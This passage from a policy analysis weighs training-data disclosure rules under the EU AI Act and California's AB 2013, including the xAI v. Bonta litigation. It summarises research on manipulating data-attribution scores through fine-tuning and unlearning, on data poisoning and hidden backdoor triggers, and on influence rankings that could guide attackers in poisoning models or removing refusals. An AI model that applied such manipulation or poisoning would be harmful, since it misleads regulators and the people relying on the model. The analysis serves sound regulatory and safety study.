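The order of the three sources depends on how the test results are averaged. The plain averages are 9.7 points for the code, 4.0 for the documents and 0.7 for the books. But a change of one point means more on a stable test than on a noisy one. If scores vary between training runs by 3 points on coding, 0.5 on trivia and 1 on refusals, dividing each effect by that variation gives averages of 2.7 for the code, 4.0 for the documents and 1.1 for the books. This puts the documents first instead of the code.

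Lawmakers could instead require disclosure if a source crosses the threshold on any test, but then chance takes over as the list of tests grows. Take 20 sources that have no effect on any of 50 tests, and a threshold of two standard errors in either direction. Each comparison has about a 4.6% chance of crossing the threshold by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that a given source crosses it at least once is

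$$1-(1-0.046)^{50}\approx 0.90,$$

so the developer would name about 18 of the 20 for no reason. Holding the chance of even one false alarm to 5% takes a threshold of about four standard errors. With three training runs on each side and the variation assumed earlier, that is 6.6 points, which would hide most of the effects that anyone wants to know about.

No threshold helps with a behavior that the annex leaves out. A regulator writing the list in 2024 would have had little reason to test whether training on insecure code makes a model praise Nazis, because researchers first reported that effect in 2025. Even their tests missed misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues later found. A backdoor is harder still to detect, because only a test that contains the trigger reveals it. Readers could also take an influence of zero in an official table as evidence that the data is harmless, when the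 figure covers only the tests on the list.

### Who could check a score

A reader of the public summary could not check any of it, because attribution requires the training data. Without that data, an outsider can at most try to infer whether a particular text was in it, which *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* treats as a separate task. A regulator that had the data but not the model could train a stand-in with a similar architecture, with mixed results. In the same study's experiment on a music generator, a stand-in about half the size scored 0.45 on the datamodeling test, compared with 0.46 for an exact copy, but one with 50% more layers scored only 0.29.

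The AI Office is better placed because it can obtain documents and access to models, but it would still need computing power. If one full run on the invented corpus costs $107 million, as estimated earlier, checking a single source with six proxy models, each using 1% of that compute, would cost about $6.4 million.

Even then, the check might be inconclusive because, unlike token counts, estimates of influence have statistical error. Suppose the developer reports an influence of 0.8 points, just below the threshold, and the regulator measures 1.4. If each figure has a standard error of 1.6 points, the difference of 0.6 has a standard error of 2.3, so both sides could be honest.

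People can sometimes spot a doubtful list without any access. In a copyright case described in Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. The judge told Meta's lawyer that the likelihood of its having used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". A doubtful influence figure would be harder to spot this way, because nobody has a comparable sense of how many points nine magazine issues should add to a benchmark score.

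California would have more trouble than the EU enforcing an influence rule. AB 2013 has no enforcement provision, so the state would probably have to rely on its general unfair competition law, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. The state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce AB 2013, according to Popular AI. The money might pay for reading summaries, but an influence rule would also require people who can audit a training run.

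### Lowering a score without removing the data

A developer that wants to keep a source off the list could choose tests on which the model does well with or without that source, or pick whichever accepted method gives the source the lowest influence score. Several experiments show that a developer could also change influence scores through training.

The most relevant study is *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026), which examined payment by influence. The researchers trained a small language model on 20 popular out-of-copyright books and treated the writers of 15 of them as people the developer had to pay. An independent party with its own copy of the data calculated which passages had most influenced the model's text and divided the money accordingly. The developer could not see the scores and did not know the method.

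The researchers then trained the model further on the 15 books. The authors' share of the money fell by 9.1% under TRAK and 6.9% under LoGra, another method that compares gradients. When the researchers also trained the model to unlearn the five free books, the share fell by up to 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra. The worst-hit author lost 88.6% under TRAK.

Keating and colleagues attribute this to gradients, which shrink as a model learns a text and grow as it forgets one. Extra training on a book can therefore reduce its measured influence even as the model comes to rely on it more. In support of this explanation, an AI judge correctly identified which book the model's writing resembled in 82% of cases after the strongest version of the attack, up from 67% before.

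A commercial developer would probably not go that far, because the model's accuracy at predicting the next token in unseen passages from the paid books fell from 68% to 48%. Fine-tuning alone reduced accuracy only to 61%, but it also moved the scores less. The experiment is small, but fine-tuning on valuable data is normal practice, so an honest developer could shift its scores in the same direction by accident, even if the method were kept secret.

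The choice of method also greatly affects the result. After the strongest attack, the 15 authors received 26 cents of each dollar under TRAK and 60 cents under LoGra, for the same model. If a rule required disclosure of any group responsible for at least half the influence, these books would have to be disclosed under LoGra but not under TRAK.

Earlier work had found similar weaknesses in simpler models. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) trained image classifiers so that a chosen training image would rank as the most influential. Depending on the dataset, they succeeded in 64% to 88% of attempts while losing no more than 3 percentage points of accuracy. In other tests, rescaling a model's parameters changed the influence scores without changing its accuracy. They also proved that some examples resist this kind of manipulation in any model.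 A developer trying to hide a source would want to lower its rank, not raise it, but if the rule covered only the ten most influential sources, the developer could push that source off the list by raising others.

Yadav and colleagues distinguish between faking the scores and manipulating the model. An auditor who can submit test cases can catch fake scores, because real scores follow a mathematical pattern that fake ones are unlikely to match. If the developer instead calculates the scores correctly for a manipulated model, the auditor needs the training pipeline or its logs to detect the manipulation. An influence rule would therefore have to require developers to keep those logs.

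Suppliers can also distort the influence ranking a developer publishes, even if the developer follows every rule. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, a 2024 study of payments to data providers, small changes to a provider's own data raised its compensation to between 185% and 643% of the original amount.

Requiring ablations would defeat the tricks that work on gradients, since an ablation compares how two models behave, but it would leave developers an easier trick. A developer that wanted to avoid naming a book collection could add a second collection from which the model would learn much the same things, so that removing either one alone would change little. An inspector would struggle to object, because collecting more good books is also a sensible way to train a model.

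### Gaming a size count

Developers can game a percentage threshold too. In the invented corpus, a public dataset of 250 billion tokens would be just above the 240-billion threshold. If the developer added 400 billion tokens of other public text, the threshold would rise to 252 billion and the developer could leave the dataset unnamed. It would pay for about 3% more training. The developer could also fetch the same pages itself, which would move them from the list of datasets to the list of domains. It could also measure domains in whichever unit suits it best.

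These maneuvers leave evidence in the files, and the European Commission could stop most of them with better drafting. A threshold fixed in tokens, such as 10 billion, would not rise when a developer adds filler. A rule based on influence has no equally simple fix, because the influence score depends on how the developer trains the model and on everything else in the data.

### *xAI v. Bonta*

California is in a legal dispute over whether a government can force developers to publish even basic facts about their training data. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and asked a federal court to suspend the disclosure law, AB 2013, during the case.

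xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of the company's datasets as trade secrets. xAI argues that rivals who learned its sources would acquire the ones they lack. Sizes would show them where their own data falls short, and cleaning methods would show what xAI believes improves a model most. Its lawyers give the example of legal data, which many developers take from the courts' own websites, though one that also thinks of a less obvious source may gain an advantage.

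xAI makes three constitutional claims. The first is that forced publication destroys its trade secrets, and so takes its property without compensation. The second is that the law compels it to speak. The third is that the law is too vague, partly because "dataset" and "high-level summary" have no definition. xAI also argues that consumers care how a model performs and have no use for details about its data, which would mainly help competitors.

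Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets. But xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, and it acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping data. In the order, he criticized xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He considered the vagueness claim too abstract at this stage, noting that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty.

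The speech claim came closest to succeeding. Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which gets less protection than other speech. The state must still show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He rejected the idea that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but there was little evidence on whether California demands too much. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, but it needed to show that it was likely to win.

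xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Its opening brief argues that the state's only stated interest was "consumer curiosity", and that the lower court had acknowledged this was not enough, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, Popular AI reports. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the disclosure duty remains in force in the meantime.

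The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) supports the law. Its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, calls AB 2013 "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label". LASST wants the court to apply a lenient test that American courts use for disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also favors a relaxed standard because accurate product information helps users make decisions, as its *xAI v. Bonta* explains.

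If the judges adopt the strictest test, they could endanger other American AI transparency laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Even the intermediate test would give companies a stronger basis for suing.

An influence rule would be harder to defend than AB 2013 against both property and free-speech claims. xAI lost on trade secrets largely because it could not identify a specific one. A developer ordered to publish influence scores could identify a table of results from expensive private experiments. It could also argue that the scores are not purely factual, since they depend on disputed choices of test, method and replacement data. The ingredient-label argument applies much better to a list of datasets than to an estimate of each dataset's effect.

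Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. Complying with the blocked rules generally requires more estimation, but that does not establish that the court blocked them for that reason.

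### What a ranking would give away

Competitors would learn more from an influence ranking than from a list of sizes. A list of sizes shows what a developer collected, but competitors must still find out which parts were worth collecting. A rival with a ranking of Ai2's candidate math sources, for example, could skip most of the tests that Ai2 ran on them. Ai2 publishes its findings voluntarily, but a company that sells access to its models has more to lose by doing so.

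A ranking could also help people who want to poison a model. If it showed that a small public forum strongly influences how models answer medical questions, an attacker would know where to post. A list of the data that made a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests would help anyone who wanted to remove those refusals from an open model. A ranking probably adds less danger for backdoors, because an attacker does not need an influential website to publish a few hundred documents. Size lists carry some of the same risk, since they confirm which large sites developers scrape.

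Confidential filing with a regulator would deal with most of this. SB 53, a California law on the safety of advanced AI, lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish and keeps them out of the government's public reports. Sokhansanj calls these provisions a "safety valve" and says they also make a claim that the state has taken a developer's property less likely to succeed. AB 2013 gives developers no way to mark information as confidential, which is one of xAI's complaints.

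Confidentiality might also help against the speech claim. Judge Bernal distinguished public disclosures from reports to the government, and treated AB 2013 as a public disclosure. But xAI's motion cites a 2024 decision in which the Ninth Circuit applied its strictest test to reports that social media companies had to submit about their moderation policies, so filing with an official might not be enough to defeat the claim.

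Only the regulator would then have the information. That may be acceptable for a table of refusal rates, which the AI Office could use to decide which models to examine. But disclosure to the regulator alone would not help a customer choosing between two models or a researcher outside government, for whom influence was supposed to be more informative than size.

### Five triggers for one corpus

A disclosure rule can reflect influence without using it as the trigger. Three alternative triggers use information developers already have: how heavily they train on a source, why they included it, and what they found when they tested it. The invented corpus of 12 trillion tokens shows how these triggers compare with volume share and measured influence.

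A 3% threshold based on volume share covers only the very large web collections. The same threshold based on sampling weight also covers the book set (3.3%) but not the code set (1.6%).

Sampling weight becomes more useful if the developer calculates it separately for each stage. A 3% threshold for each stage would cover CraneMath, the synthetic math set in Olmo 3's midtraining. It would also cover the 50 million tokens of documents about AI behavior if the developer put them in a final stage of 1 billion tokens, but not if it scattered them through pre-training. Regulators would have to define "stage", because otherwise a developer could combine that last billion tokens with the 9 billion before them and reduce the documents' share from 5% to 0.5%.

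A rule based on measured influence would probably put the code set on the list, because code greatly improves scores on coding tests. The documents would be listed only if the rule covered conduct and the developer tested them with a capable enough model. The book set might or might not be listed, because it could have a clear effect on long stories but none on general benchmarks, and another source might replace most of what it contributes.

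Category flags apply whatever the amount, as the rule for allergens does. They could cover data meant to shape a model's conduct or values. For the 50 million tokens, the developer would state what the documents teach, which model wrote them and under what instructions, and when in training the developer used them. Readers would learn more about the documents from this than from any of the size thresholds, and it requires no experiment.

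A flag for data about AI behavior has to depend on the developer's purpose. A large web crawl contains nearly everything, so if the presence of such text were enough, every developer would tick the box and readers would learn nothing. But a test based on purpose would not count the insecure code that made GPT-4o misaligned, or bad advice on car maintenance, as data about conduct. A developer could also describe stories about well-behaved AIs as ordinary fiction, though its internal plans would show otherwise if a regulator asked for them.

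Flags could also cover data that developers leave out. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that removing data that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons is probably the best safeguard against such misuse. It adds that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done so. A short statement of which categories the developer filtered out, and from which stages, would address this problem without listing any dangerous sources.

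The last option is a duty to report ablations that the developer has already run. Meta would have had to report that adding LibGen books improved its benchmark scores. In the invented corpus, the developer would probably have tested the code and the books before paying to train on them, and might have tested the documents too. The regulator would receive results from the people best equipped to produce them, and the developer would have to do little more than write them up.

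A duty to report findings could discourage testing, because a developer that must report every finding about dangerous behavior has a reason not to look for any. The risk is lower for tests of ability, which developers need to build a competitive model. Confidential filing would lower it further. Developers could also report selectively, so the duty would have to cover failed and inconclusive tests and require logs that a regulator could compare with the report.

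In the table, "judgment" marks an entry that rests on an assessment instead of the corpus's figures, a definition or an earlier calculation.

| Trigger | What it reveals | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume share above 3% | The large web collections | The code set, the book set and the purpose of the documents | Almost no computing; little secrecy (judgment) |
| Sampling weight above 3%, overall or in any stage | The web collections and the book set, plus the documents if they fill 5% of a final stage | The code set, unless one stage emphasizes it; documents scattered through pre-training | Almost no computing; part of the data mix |
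| Measured influence above one point | Probably the code set; perhaps the books and the documents (judgment) | Redundant sources and untested behaviors | Up to $67 million for 63 proxies; a lot of secrecy if public (judgment) |
| Category flags, whatever the amount | The documents, their purpose and how the developer made them | Harmful effects that nobody intended | Little computing; disputes over labels (judgment) |
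| Ablations already run | Effects the developer has measured, probably including code and books (judgment) | Anything the developer did not test | No new training; a lot of secrecy if public, and less testing (judgment) |

None of the five would reveal poisoned documents that the developer had not found.

### What existing law allows

The European Commission could add some of these triggers without new legislation. The AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content and leaves the template to the AI Office. That wording easily covers a field for the subject and purpose of synthetic data and a flag for data meant to shape the model's behavior. It probably also covers a threshold based on sampling weight. The Commission would have to reconsider its decision to keep the exact mix private, but naming the sources above a threshold reveals less than publishing every source's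 weight.

Reported ablations fit better under Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI of the Act, which require providers to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, including how they obtained and selected their data and why they made their main design choices. An ablation that a developer used to choose its data arguably belongs in this documentation, which the public would not see. Free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A duty to measure influence and publish the results would almost certainly require an amendment, since a source's effect on a model is not part of the "content used for training".

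In the EU, the combination that requires the least legal change is a public summary with category flags and sampling weights by stage, backed by confidential records of ablations. A developer could fill in the summary from its existing records, and the AI Office could compare the stated purposes with the ablation results.

Category flags would fit in an existing item of California's law, which covers how datasets further the system's intended purpose. xAI asks whether that item forces it to reveal "how it values individual datasets" or lets it state only that the data makes the model more effective. The first reading would nearly require ablation results. It is hard to reconcile with a "high-level summary", and no court has adopted it.

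The twelve items cover the number of data points but not sampling weight, which is how often the model trains on them. The list is open-ended, so the state could argue that a summary should include sampling weight, but that is the kind of open-ended power Judge Forrest asked about. California would need new legislation to be confident it could require sampling weights or ablation results, and to let developers file the sensitive parts confidentially.
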